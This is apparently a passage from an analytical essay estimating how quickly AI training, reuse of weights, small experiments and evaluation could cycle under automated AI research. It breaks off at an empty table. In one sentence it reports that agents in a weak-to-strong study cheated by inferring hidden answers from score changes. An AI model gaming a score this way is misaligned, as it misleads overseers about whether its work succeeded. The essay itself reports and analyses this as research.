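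The models' mixture-of-experts architecture probably helped too. It sends each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If a model uses 8 of 256 experts for each token, the average expert sees about 3% of the batch, or 3 million tokens out of 100 million. Experts often hold more than 90% of the weights, so most of the model trains at a much smaller batch size than the reported one.

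Smaller tests give similar results. *Muon* (2025) reports that the optimizer needs 10–15% fewer tokens than AdamW to reach the same loss, and that this advantage persists or grows at larger batch sizes. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model on a fixed amount of text. When the batch grew from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens, AdamW's loss rose from 3.37 to 3.96, while a SOAP variant's rose only from 3.31 to 3.36. If using four times as many chips keeps the time per step constant, the variant would match AdamW's small-batch loss in 8 minutes instead of 25.

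Muon and SOAP do more calculation at each step, which could cancel the saving. *Runtime-Orchestrated Second-Order Optimization for Scalable LLM Training* (2026) describes a way for chips to keep training with slightly outdated optimizer calculations while new ones finish. With this method, SOAP and a similar optimizer beat AdamW in elapsed time on models of up to 7 billion weights.

### Communication and delay

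A lab can also use extra chips to shorten each step without enlarging the batch, by giving each chip a smaller piece of the model. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) works out how far this can go.

Smaller pieces of work need more communication for the same amount of arithmetic. The arithmetic a chip does is like the volume of a cube, and the data it has to move is like the surface. A cube half as wide has an eighth of the volume but a quarter of the surface. An Nvidia H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its main memory. If the matrices it multiplies have fewer than about 900 rows and columns, it spends part of its time waiting for data.

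Some delay also remains no matter how many chips are used. Even a tiny matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, and a message between chips takes microseconds more, so Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for both. A model with 100 blocks of layers needs two multiplications per block on the forward pass and two on the backward pass, all in sequence. Each step therefore takes 400 multiplications, or 3.6 milliseconds. At 4 million tokens a step, 17 trillion tokens take 4.25 million steps, so the run must last more than four hours.

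Moving data becomes a problem long before that. For a three-month run on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that the chips start to spend much of their time waiting at about 2 × 10²⁸ operations, and that anything beyond about 2 × 10³¹ is impossible. In their equations, both limits grow with the square of the run's length. It follows that, for a run of C operations,

shortest efficient run = 3 months × √(C / (2 × 10²⁸))

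The table applies this to three sizes of run, for a model without experts, with 100 blocks and batches of 4 million tokens.

| Operations | Shortest efficient run | H100s needed | Absolute minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 6.4 days | 450,000 | 4–5 hours |
| 10²⁷ | 20 days | 1.4 million | about 15 hours |
| 10²⁸ | 65 days | 4.5 million | about 2 days |

A lab can shorten a run below the efficient length by adding chips, but this wastes some of their time. In this range, using ten times as many chips makes the run roughly five times shorter, so its cost roughly doubles. Near the absolute minimum length, adding chips doesn't shorten the run any further.

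All of these times shrink in proportion as the batch grows, because a run with fewer steps has more time for each one. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed that the critical batch size grows slowly, with the sixth root of training computation. When they tried a cube root instead, which DeepSeek's published results suggest, the largest efficient three-month run rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ operations. The square-root rule for data falls between the two, at about the fourth root of computation if model size and data grow together. In 2024 Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also doubted that more elaborate optimizers would ever be practical for frontier training, but NVIDIA's results have since weakened that doubt.

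In reinforcement learning, larger batches also make better use of each chip. Generating answers one token at a time leaves computing power unused, so a chip can generate more answers at once in only a little more time. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found that larger batches, with the step size retuned, cut the time to reach a target score by up to 29% on the same hardware.

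### How short a frontier run could be

On these figures, a lab could pretrain a model with 10²⁶ operations in about a week, using some 450,000 chips of H100 speed. The total computation would hardly change, and neither would the cost of about $140 million, provided the lab had other uses for the chips afterwards. At $2 per chip-hour, Anthropic's spending on computing would pay for about 2.3 million such chips around the clock, so the run would occupy a fifth of them for a week. But those chips also have to serve customers and run experiments, and they are probably spread over several sites, while a run this fast needs its chips to be closely linked.

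Cutting the run from a week to little more than a day would take about 4.5 million chips and cost roughly twice as much if the batch stayed at 4 million tokens. With a batch of 17 million tokens, where Merrill's measurements flattened out, about 1.9 million chips could finish in a day and a half at nearly the original cost. Faster links between chips would also shorten the run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated a cluster in which every H100 had the fast connections that normally join only the eight chips in one server. It could efficiently handle a three-month run 20 times larger than a cluster with normal connections could, which implies that a run of 10²⁶ operations could finish in about a day and a half even with the 4-million-token batch.

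Training a smaller model on more text can also save time, because each step is faster and the model tolerates larger batches. In Bergsma and colleagues' large-batch tests, models with 266 million weights trained on 80 tokens per weight needed less time and computation than models with 610 million weights trained on 20 tokens per weight.

The calculations leave out chip failures. If chips fail at a constant rate, using more chips to shorten a run doesn't change the number of failures as long as the total chip-hours stay the same, but each failure interrupts more chips.

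The usable batch size is the most important assumption, and all the estimates here come from training on mostly fresh text. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) trained a model of 1.5 billion weights repeatedly on the same billion tokens and found that the best batch was 64 sequences, against 512 to 2,048 in public recipes for models of similar size. Larger batches made the model overfit sooner. If labs run short of good text and have to repeat it, and the effect holds at their scale, a batch eight times smaller would lengthen the 6.4-day run to about seven weeks.

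## Reusing trained weights instead of starting again

Every run length given so far assumes that training starts from random weights. A lab with a good model can instead train it further, use its outputs to train another model, or copy its weights into a new design. Each option reduces the remaining computation, so it saves time even without extra chips.

### Resuming training

The main difficulty in resuming a finished run is choosing the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. Labs usually lower it at the end of pretraining, and at that final rate the model learns very little from new data. Raising it back to its maximum causes a sharp drop in performance. *Small LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work in which raising it to only 10–20% of the maximum avoided much of that drop.

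A lab can avoid the problem by holding the learning rate constant for most of the run and saving a checkpoint before lowering it. It then finishes one copy for use and keeps training another. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes such a schedule, in which the rate ends at a tenth of its peak.

Continued pretraining means training an existing model further on a large body of new text. Its main risk, according to the survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026), is catastrophic forgetting, in which learning from the new text erases abilities the model learned earlier. The usual remedy is replay, or mixing in some of the original kind of data. A small run can be quick; in *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), training a model of 8 billion weights on 910 million tokens, with 10% replay, took about 41 hours on eight H100s.

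Mid-training also starts from trained weights. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists better data, changes to the learning rate and longer inputs among its ingredients. Mid-training can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 by training Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 further, mostly on code, before reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) found that, in a trial on a smaller model, the benefit of the extra pretraining carried over to reinforcement learning.

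The benefit of reusing trained weights is not guaranteed. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), supervised mid-training made the Qwen3-8B base model worse at mathematics and science questions. Adding reinforcement learning brought its average to 36.6%, barely above the base model's 35.7%.

### One base model for a year

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and was still building on its weights a year later. The later models needed far fewer training tokens than the original run, which used 14.8 trillion according to the model page *DeepSeek V3.1 Base*.

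| Model | Starting point | Tokens of new pretraining | Compared with V3's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | Random weights | 14.8 trillion | 100% |
| V3.1 | V3 | 839 billion | 5.7% |
| V3.2 | Last version of V3.1 | 946 billion | 6.4% |
| V4-Flash | New run | 32 trillion | 216% |
| V4-Pro | New run | 33 trillion | 223% |

V3's original training run took just under two months. At that speed, the additional training would take about three days for V3.1 and three and a half for V3.2. The real times were probably longer, because long documents need more computation per token.

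V3.1's extra training taught the model to handle longer texts. DeepSeek also changed the post-training, and together these changes improved some abilities much more than others. Without writing out its reasoning, V3.1 solved 66.0% of the coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 45.4% for the March 2025 version of V3. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, it scored 83.7%, compared with 81.2%.

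DeepSeek changed the model's architecture for V3.2. In ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, the model compares each token with every token before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek attached a small network, called an indexer, that selects 2,048 earlier tokens for the model to attend to.

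1. DeepSeek froze the old weights and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens, to predict which tokens the existing attention relied on.
2. It then switched on the selection and trained all the weights for 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens, so that the model could adapt.

At the end of a 128,000-token text, the main attention now covers about a sixtieth as many tokens as before, which makes the model cheaper to run on long texts. With the same post-training, the converted model performed about as well as its predecessor. DeepSeek then spent the equivalent of more than 10% of the pretraining cost on post-training V3.2, which performed similarly to GPT-5 on several reasoning benchmarks.

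### What the old training is worth

A checkpoint gives further training a head start but can also make it less productive. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured both effects in more than 450 runs on models of up to 1 billion weights. They trained each base model on D₁ tokens, then continued on D₂ tokens, for instance of code. The final loss followed

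L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + E

E is the loss that no amount of training removes, and A and the alphas are positive constants. A larger D₁ lowers the loss at the start of the second stage but also weakens the effect of D₂, so each doubling of the new data removes a smaller share of the loss above E.

Liew and Kato give 10¹⁷ tokens of earlier training as an example of the point at which new data would stop helping. By that figure, a base model trained on 10 trillion tokens would have an exponent about a fifth smaller than one trained on 1 trillion. If the exponent fell from 0.05 to 0.04, doubling the new data would remove 2.7% of the removable loss instead of 3.4%. The experiments covered only much smaller sizes, but these figures suggest a gradual decline.

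Researchers call this loss of the ability to learn "loss of plasticity". More pretraining can also reduce the computation that later training needs. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit* (2026) trained checkpoints of a 1.4-billion-weight model on reasoning problems of increasing length. The checkpoint from step 100,000 reached level 24 with about a ninth of the computation that the one from step 1,000 needed. The two results are compatible because a better start can outweigh slower learning when the further training is short.

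The head start also depends on how much the new text resembles the old. *Predictable Scaling Laws of Optimal Hyperparameters for LLM Continued Pre-training* (2026) estimates how much training on a new body of text a model started from scratch would need to match an existing model's loss on that text. Matching a model of 8 billion weights trained on 6 trillion tokens would take 7.0 × 10²⁰ operations, or only about 18 billion tokens of the new text. Matching a mixture-of-experts model trained on 5 trillion tokens would take about 100 billion. These estimates understate the value of the old weights because they ignore what the model can do outside the new text.

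### Distillation

In distillation, a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the actual next token alone, such as which other tokens would have fitted nearly as well.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) compared distillation with ordinary pretraining, using models of 143 million to 12.6 billion weights. Distillation gave a lower loss for the same computation if the teacher already existed and the student's training was not too long. With enough data, ordinary pretraining matched or beat it. If the lab had to train a teacher for just one student, distillation was always worse. Distillation can therefore produce smaller models quickly, but only after a large run.

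The savings in post-training are easier to see. In on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains, the student learns from its own answers.

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The teacher calculates the probability it would have given each token.
3. Each token's score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's. If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher gave it 5%, the score is −2.3.
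4. The training software makes high-scoring tokens more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, as in reinforcement learning.

On-policy distillation shows the student model where its answer went wrong, whereas a single score for the whole answer shows only that it was wrong. Thinking Machines cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team for a model of 8 billion weights that began with 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised that score to 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. On 100 chips, distillation would take 18 hours and reinforcement learning about seven and a half days. According to *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), one update takes about the same amount of computation with either method, so the saving comes mainly from needing fewer updates. The comparison leaves out the computation used to train the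 teacher.

Several labs also train separate specialists in parallel, in fields such as mathematics and coding, then distil them all into one student. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (Hugging Face, 2026) notes that these specialists are usually copies of the student's base model, not larger models. If five specialists each need a week of reinforcement learning, a lab with enough chips can train them all in one week before distilling them, instead of spending five weeks on one model.

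Distillation can also repair forgetting. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, which made it worse at following instructions. Distilling from the earlier version restored that ability while keeping the new knowledge. Hugging Face reports that the developers of GLM-5, a Chinese open model, use a similar method to recover abilities lost during successive stages of reinforcement learning.

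### Can a student overtake its teacher?

In Busbridge and colleagues' distillation experiments, some student models reached a lower loss than their teachers. But in the paper's formula, a student's loss approaches its teacher's as the student gets larger and trains on more data. A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student if the student cannot learn to imitate it. Copying a model's outputs is therefore a poor way to keep improving on the best models.

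*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the difference between a small model before and after reinforcement learning to train a stronger one, rather than having it copy the small model's overall behaviour. The method raised the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3 model from 48.3% to 58.3% on AIME 2024 in four hours on eight A100 chips. A lab with a new base model might be able to reuse some earlier reinforcement learning instead of repeating all of it. The stronger model still needs its own pretraining, and the transferred improvement covers only what the smaller model learned.

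### Growing and converting models

A lab can grow a model by putting its weights into a larger network and continuing training. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues tested a simple way of doing this on language models of up to 1.2 billion weights in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026). They multiplied the old weights by 0.4, filled the new positions with zeros and added random noise throughout. Shrinking the old weights keeps them from dominating, and the noise lets the new parts learn different things.

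Doubling the model's size was the most reliable choice. Beyond a certain growth factor, a fresh model learned just as fast. The benefit was largest below 20 training tokens per weight and faded as training got longer. V3 trained on 400 tokens for each weight it uses at a time, so a similar model might gain little from being grown this way. Mallik and colleagues note that large-scale developers rarely use the method. Liew and Kato likewise found that a model grown from 0.5 to 1 billion weights started ahead of a fresh one but eventually fell behind, even though they left out the compute used to train the smaller model.

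A lab can also begin a run with few layers and add copies of them later. *UpLoop* (2026) cites a case in which this method reached the usual final depth with about 77% of the computation. If time fell in proportion, a 90-day run would take about 69 days.

Conversion changes a model's design, not just its size. To turn an ordinary model into a mixture of experts, developers typically copy one of its blocks several times and let the copies specialise during further training. *STAPLE* (2026) notes that making the copies differ can require a larger training budget or additional stages. The *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) used 85 billion tokens to convert an existing model of 4 billion weights to a new attention method, compared with 400 billion to train a smaller model with that method from scratch.

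### Changes that need a fresh run

A trained model is hard to switch to a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The model has a learned vector for every token, and its other weights depend on how the old tokenizer divides text. A lab can create vectors for new tokens and retrain, but replacing the whole vocabulary disrupts much more of the model. Even when DeepSeek trained V4 from scratch, it kept V3's tokenizer and added only a few special tokens.

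Distillation can transfer skills between models with different tokenizers, because the student's tokenizer can process text the teacher generates. DeepSeek trained Qwen and Llama models on R1's written reasoning this way. Scoring individual tokens is harder when the two models divide text differently, but *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites methods for doing so.

A lab that finds a good collection of code can use it in mid-training within days. A better way to select all its pretraining text is harder to exploit fully, because a short continuation adds only a small amount of newly selected text compared with what the model has already seen. Training the old model on 32 trillion newly selected tokens would take about as long as training a new one of the same size.

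V4 used new data, a new optimizer, a new attention mechanism and different connections between layers. The smaller version, V4-Flash, uses 13 billion weights per token, compared with V3.2's 37 billion, but its base model beat V3.2's on most of DeepSeek's benchmarks. The rule of six operations per active weight per token gives about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining V4-Flash and 3.3 × 10²⁴ for the original V3. Starting again therefore produced a better base model with about a quarter less computation, even without counting the further training that went into V3.1 and V3.2.

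DeepSeek has continued to alternate between the two approaches. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the company refreshed V4-Flash by fine-tuning it. In September 2026, DeepSeek introduced V4.1-Flash, which has another new architecture. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) says that the model was trained on images from the start of pretraining. DeepSeek credits the model's results partly to new pretraining methods and is phasing out the larger V4-Pro (DeepSeek, 2026).

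On this evidence, reusing weights can deliver, in days or weeks, most of the gains in reasoning, coding and tool use that a lab makes over several months. It can also bring some improvements in architecture sooner. It is much less able to provide the benefits of a redesigned base model trained on better data throughout. If DeepSeek had kept V3's weights, it would still be using nearly three times as many weights per token as V4-Flash does.

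## Small experiments in place of full runs, and the comparison with laboratory science

A lab needs a full run to produce a redesigned base model, but it doesn't need one for every idea it considers. The Olmo 3 team, for example, worked out its recipe on smaller models first. The more questions a lab can settle with small experiments, the less pretraining research resembles a science in which researchers have to wait for natural processes.

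### The laboratory comparison

In much of biology, the organism determines how long an experiment takes. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, which go through six or seven generations a day. About 15 years passed before one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The standard international test for whether a chemical causes cancer normally exposes rats to it for two years. A cleverer biologist might pick a better chemical to test, but would still wait two years for the result.

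A training run is similar in that its steps have to happen in order, so nobody can work out the finished weights without doing them. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say long training runs are probably the most important process of this kind in AI research, though they know of no direct evidence on how much such processes would slow progress. They expect AI agents to test many changes to AI quickly, while advances in fields such as biology may depend on slower feedback from the real world.

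AI research differs from laboratory science in other ways. Measuring what two years of exposure do to a rat takes two years, but AI researchers can often test an idea on a small model and extrapolate. Discoveries in AI can also shorten later training runs, whereas a two-year rat study takes just as long however many came before it. And besides its experimental results, a full training run produces a model that can do research itself.

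### Extrapolating from small runs

Biologists use stand-ins too, such as cells in a dish in place of patients. A small language model is a more convenient stand-in, because researchers can train the same design at many sizes and see how the results change. The loss usually stays close to a curve called a scaling law:

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

C is the computation used, and E is the loss that no amount of computation removes. Researchers find A and α by fitting the curve to their runs. If E is 1.50, and runs of 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations reach losses of 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14, then each tenfold increase in computation removes a fifth of the loss above E. If that continues, a run of 10²⁶ operations will reach about 1.76, and the largest test needed a ten-thousandth of that computation.

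Small runs save time as well as money. Suppose a lab has as much computation for experiments as a 90-day full run would use. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, point out that if experiments a thousandth of the size are just as informative, the lab can do 1,000 of them instead of one. If each experiment runs on a thirtieth of the chips, it takes 2.7 days. The lab can then run 33 rounds of 30 experiments in the 90 days and use the results of each round to plan the next.

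It is unclear whether leading labs can rely on such small experiments. Whitfill and Wu looked at how four labs divided their spending between researchers and computation from 2014 to 2024. Researchers and computation looked like good substitutes when they measured research computation in raw operations, so a lab short of chips could compensate with more or better thinking. But when they measured it by the number of near-frontier experiments it could support, extra researchers achieved almost nothing without extra experiments.

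The data can't show which version is right, because there were only 27 observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab used a third as much computation for research as for training every year. They also assumed that skill at predicting large runs from small ones stays constant. If AI researchers kept getting better at this, the number of useful experiments would grow even with the same chips.

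### The NanoGPT record

Experiments are very short in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest. Contestants try to beat the record time for training a small language model, originally one with 124 million weights, to a fixed loss on eight H100 chips. In April 2026 METR reviewed the contest's first 77 records, which had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. By October the record was 39.9 seconds. Brunborg (2026) then cut it to 6.7 seconds in *N-gram hinted language modeling* by giving the model hints based on n-grams, which are short sequences of tokens.

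The experiment is now about 400 times shorter than when the contest began, so testing a new idea takes less time. Random variation can hide a 1% gain, and in a later study METR ran each promising program at least 40 times. Forty runs take nearly an hour at 86 seconds each, but less than five minutes at 6.7 seconds each.

Frontier training hasn't become 400 times faster. Most of the first 20 records came from adopting or adapting techniques from outside the contest. Some of the contest's own inventions did spread to much larger models. The optimizer Muon, for example, first appeared as the contest's third record, and METR notes that the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it. N-gram hints will probably help large models less, because those models have already learned most common sequences.

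Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated all four as shallow or moderate, meaning they applied known ideas or tuned existing parts. One of the agents also found that the compiled program had been ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months. Four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people, especially since many recent human records were no deeper. Nobody outside the teams knows how many attempts failed or how much the people helped.

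METR (2026) then ran its own test, in which agents working alone started from a record of 85.56 seconds and could each spend up to $10,000 over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made the program about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while the older GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that held up when METR repeated the runs. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them small changes to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two newer models' ideas but called them "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they were less useful for other models.

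Agents have done better on a version of the contest that allows changes only to the optimizer and related settings, and counts training steps instead of seconds. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did about 10,000 runs. Claude reached the target in 2,930 steps, against a human record of 2,990, largely by combining and tuning methods that people had published. When the agents had to invent new methods, none of their ideas improved on the baseline. They also dropped some promising optimizers before tuning the learning rate for them.

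Newer models are better at this. In a later comparison of 18 models, Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* lists Claude Fable 5 at 2,726 steps after 8.7 days. That result closed 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record, which had by then fallen to about 2,600 steps.

Mythos Preview achieved a much larger gain in Anthropic's speed test, making the company's small training program run about 52 times faster. But Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it isn't a speedup of real training. Contestants had already spent almost two years improving the NanoGPT program before METR's agents started on it. Experts have also spent years improving the training code at leading labs, so 1% is probably a better guide than 52-fold to what agents like Opus 4.8 could gain there on their own.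 The comparison between Claude models on the same starting code is more informative, and it shows very fast improvement.

By METR's rough estimate, people spent about 16 hours finding each 1% improvement, and most of that time went into ideas that failed. One successful contestant told METR that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute." When experiments are this short, thinking faster or better speeds up progress, which is not true of a two-year rat study.

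### When a small result doesn't carry over

Anthropic has also tested agents on a more open-ended problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model had 0.5 billion weights and the strong one 4 billion. Both models had to judge which of two chat answers people would prefer.

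The score was the share of the performance gap a method recovered. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong model would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Each training run took less than two hours, so the agents could test many ideas. They also found ways to cheat, such as working out hidden answers from changes in their score, and Wen and colleagues recommend testing methods found by agents on new data. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming questions, while another strong one worked on mathematics but not on programming.

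The researchers then tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The method had recovered 78% of the gap in the small tests, but on Sonnet 4 it added half a percentage point, which was within random variation. It depended on the strong model's initial preferences between answers, and these were too weak on the production data to correct the labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking the model for its preferences might have worked. A single attempt with one method gives little evidence of how often small results transfer, but it shows that a large gain in small tests can disappear in production training.

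A lab that relies only on small tests can also make the opposite mistake, which is harder to notice, of discarding ideas that would work on larger models. In the small tests, most ideas that used reinforcement learning failed because the models weren't capable enough to benefit, but some of those ideas might work on larger models.

### Gains that grow with scale

Some of the most valuable advances look modest in small tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, using models of 1.6 to 29 million weights. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extending the trend to the size of 2023's models gives an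 efficiency gain of about 350 times for an early version of the transformer.

A small test can mislead. Suppose that at 10¹⁸ operations a new method is 1.02 times as efficient as the old one, and that this ratio grows by a factor of 1.3 with each tenfold increase in computation. At 10²⁶ operations the new method is 8.3 times as efficient. But at 10¹⁷ it is 0.78 times as efficient, so a researcher who tested it only at that size would reject it. Testing at several sizes would reveal the trend, but not whether it continues at larger sizes.

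The trend itself can be wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published an influential scaling law, under which extra computation should go mostly to making models larger rather than training them on more text. Two years later Google DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that model size and the amount of text should grow in equal proportion. Later researchers traced the error to several causes, including the small size of the original models and the decision not to count some of their weights. Both rules work about equally well within the range that Kaplan and colleagues tested, but Gundlach and colleagues calculate that following the 2020 rule at the scale of 2023's models would waste nearly three-quarters of the computation.

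Their own figure of 350 also depends on extending a trend from tiny models, so small errors in the trend would change it a lot. But they found that many improvements to the transformer since 2017, such as better ways of normalising its internal signals, helped by about the same factor at every size they tried. A small test is probably a good guide for changes like these.

Small tests may also overstate the benefit of some improvements, especially in data. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that combined public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. The best data reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and the best design by a factor of 3.7. But careful filtering may matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text and needs more text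 than a heavily filtered dataset contains.

In the same experiment, data and design together improved efficiency by about 1.57 times a year, compared with common estimates of around 3 times. Part of the difference probably comes from advances whose benefits appear only in larger runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured progress may come from a few such advances and from better data.

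### What still needs a full run

Labs can run experiments of many sizes between a tiny test and a full run. METR notes that the value of a pretraining method for frontier models may not be clear until a lab has spent millions of dollars on computation. A full run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $140 million, so a $3 million test uses about 2% as much computation. On the chips that would finish the full run in 90 days, the test would take about two days. A lab can therefore answer many questions about scale without waiting months.

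Some training problems appear only near full size. As models, clusters and runs grow, gradients can explode or vanish, and memory or bandwidth between chips can run short. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast experiment's write-up, much of the research on model design has gone into removing these obstacles, and small tests understate its value because these problems are rare in small models. A lab can't be sure that a new design will stay stable until it has used the design to train a model of the intended size for the intended length of time.

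A forecast of the loss is also not enough to predict how good a researcher the finished model will be, because post-training can matter more than a difference in loss, as it did with o3 and GPT-4.5. A lab can estimate the effect of post-training by testing it on smaller models, but some methods work only on models that already have abilities the smaller ones lack.

Even if small experiments answered every question about a new design, they would give the lab only a training recipe and a forecast of the model's performance. The lab would still have to train the model at full size before using it to help with the next round of research.

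## How long evaluation takes, and when the cycle has to wait for it

After training a model at full size, the lab still has to test it before the cycle is complete. Labs test for three purposes. During research, they check whether a single change helped, such as a new tool or a different learning rate. After training, they compare the finished model with the old one to decide whether to switch. They also test whether the model is safe for their own staff or the public to use.

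These tests delay the next cycle by different amounts. Every loop has to wait for some check on its changes, or it would keep the harmful ones. Comparing finished models can partly overlap with the next round. If a model looks better on quick tests, researchers can start using it while the longer tests run, and go back to the old one if the longer results are poor. Safety tests delay the cycle only if the lab requires them before internal use, not just before public release.

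### Checking a single change

Testing took most of each round in the scaffold searches described earlier. *The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures how many tokens it uses. The paper defines the RSI (recursive self-improvement) tax as the number of tokens an agent uses to improve itself, whether or not it keeps the result. Tokens used on the agent's actual tasks count separately. The tax has three main parts: verification (running old and new versions of the agent on past tasks), exploration (analysing past attempts and looking for ideas), and writing the change itself.

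The agents worked through 105 software tasks from seven projects and 89 command-line tasks, using two models with fixed weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. An agent could learn from a task only after its result on that task had counted toward its accuracy. The table shows average accuracy and total tokens across the four combinations of model and task set.

| Method | What it updates | Accuracy | Total tokens | Verification as a share of the tax |
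|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Nothing | 54.5% | 0.93 billion | |
| ReasoningBank | A memory of past strategies | 53.6% | 1.00 billion | 0% |
| Meta-Harness | Control code | 57.1% | 2.55 billion | 74.8% |
| EvoSkill | Reusable skills | 55.4% | 3.04 billion | 78.1% |
| RRSI | The scaffold, with limits on each edit | 54.9% | 2.73 billion | 93.6% |
| Simple notes | One short note | 59.2% | 0.95 billion | 0% |

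The range of 74.8% to 93.6% is a share of only the tokens used for improvement. Verification used about 61% of all tokens in RRSI. In one EvoSkill run, re-testing existing versions used 497 million tokens, while doing all 89 command-line tasks used 182 million.

The simple notes method does no checking. After every four tasks, the model rewrites a note of at most 2,048 tokens about what went wrong, and the agent reads the note before later tasks. The method matched or beat Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI in all four combinations, with 66–71% fewer tokens on average. Some of its leads were tiny, such as 70 tasks solved against Meta-Harness's 69, and each method went through each set of tasks only once. Still, checking, which uses many tokens, brought no visible advantage over these fairly short runs.

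RRSI's extra screening is meant to reject edits that help only on the tasks used to test them. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), RRSI's developers found that on benchmarks not used in the search, it did up to 4.3 percentage points better than the same search without the screening. Checking also matters more when a bad change can do more damage. A misleading note may waste some of an agent's time, while a faulty edit to its control code can stop it from working. Ren and colleagues saw this when they switched off ELITE's automatic checks.

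Zhang and colleagues measured tokens, which are a poor guide to elapsed time. About 98% of the tax for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill was input tokens, which a model processes much faster than it writes output. A lab can also run many tests at once. Each attempt at a software task had a limit of two hours, plus ten minutes for scoring, so with enough machines a batch of any size would take at most two hours and ten minutes.

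### Judging a finished model

That limit on elapsed time rises as tasks get longer. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, reports that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly as the human completion time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. An hour of human work takes an agent millions of tokens and a week takes billions, though individual tasks vary widely and the data cover only software and cybersecurity.

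A lab could save time by stopping each attempt early, but this would cut off the longest tasks first. One simulated attack on a company network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably do cybersecurity tasks that take a person about two hours, and with 50 million, tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models also gain more from a larger limit, so a short test can hide much of the improvement the lab is trying to measure.

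Longer tests take longer partly because one attempt is not enough. If two models succeed at rates p₁ and p₂, and each makes n independent attempts, the 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%, taking roughly 75 minutes per task. Each model would need about 340 attempts to bring the margin of error down to the 6.9-point gap between them. The table shows how long 340 attempts would take one model.

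| Length of one attempt | One at a time | 34 at once | All 340 at once |
|---|---|---|---|
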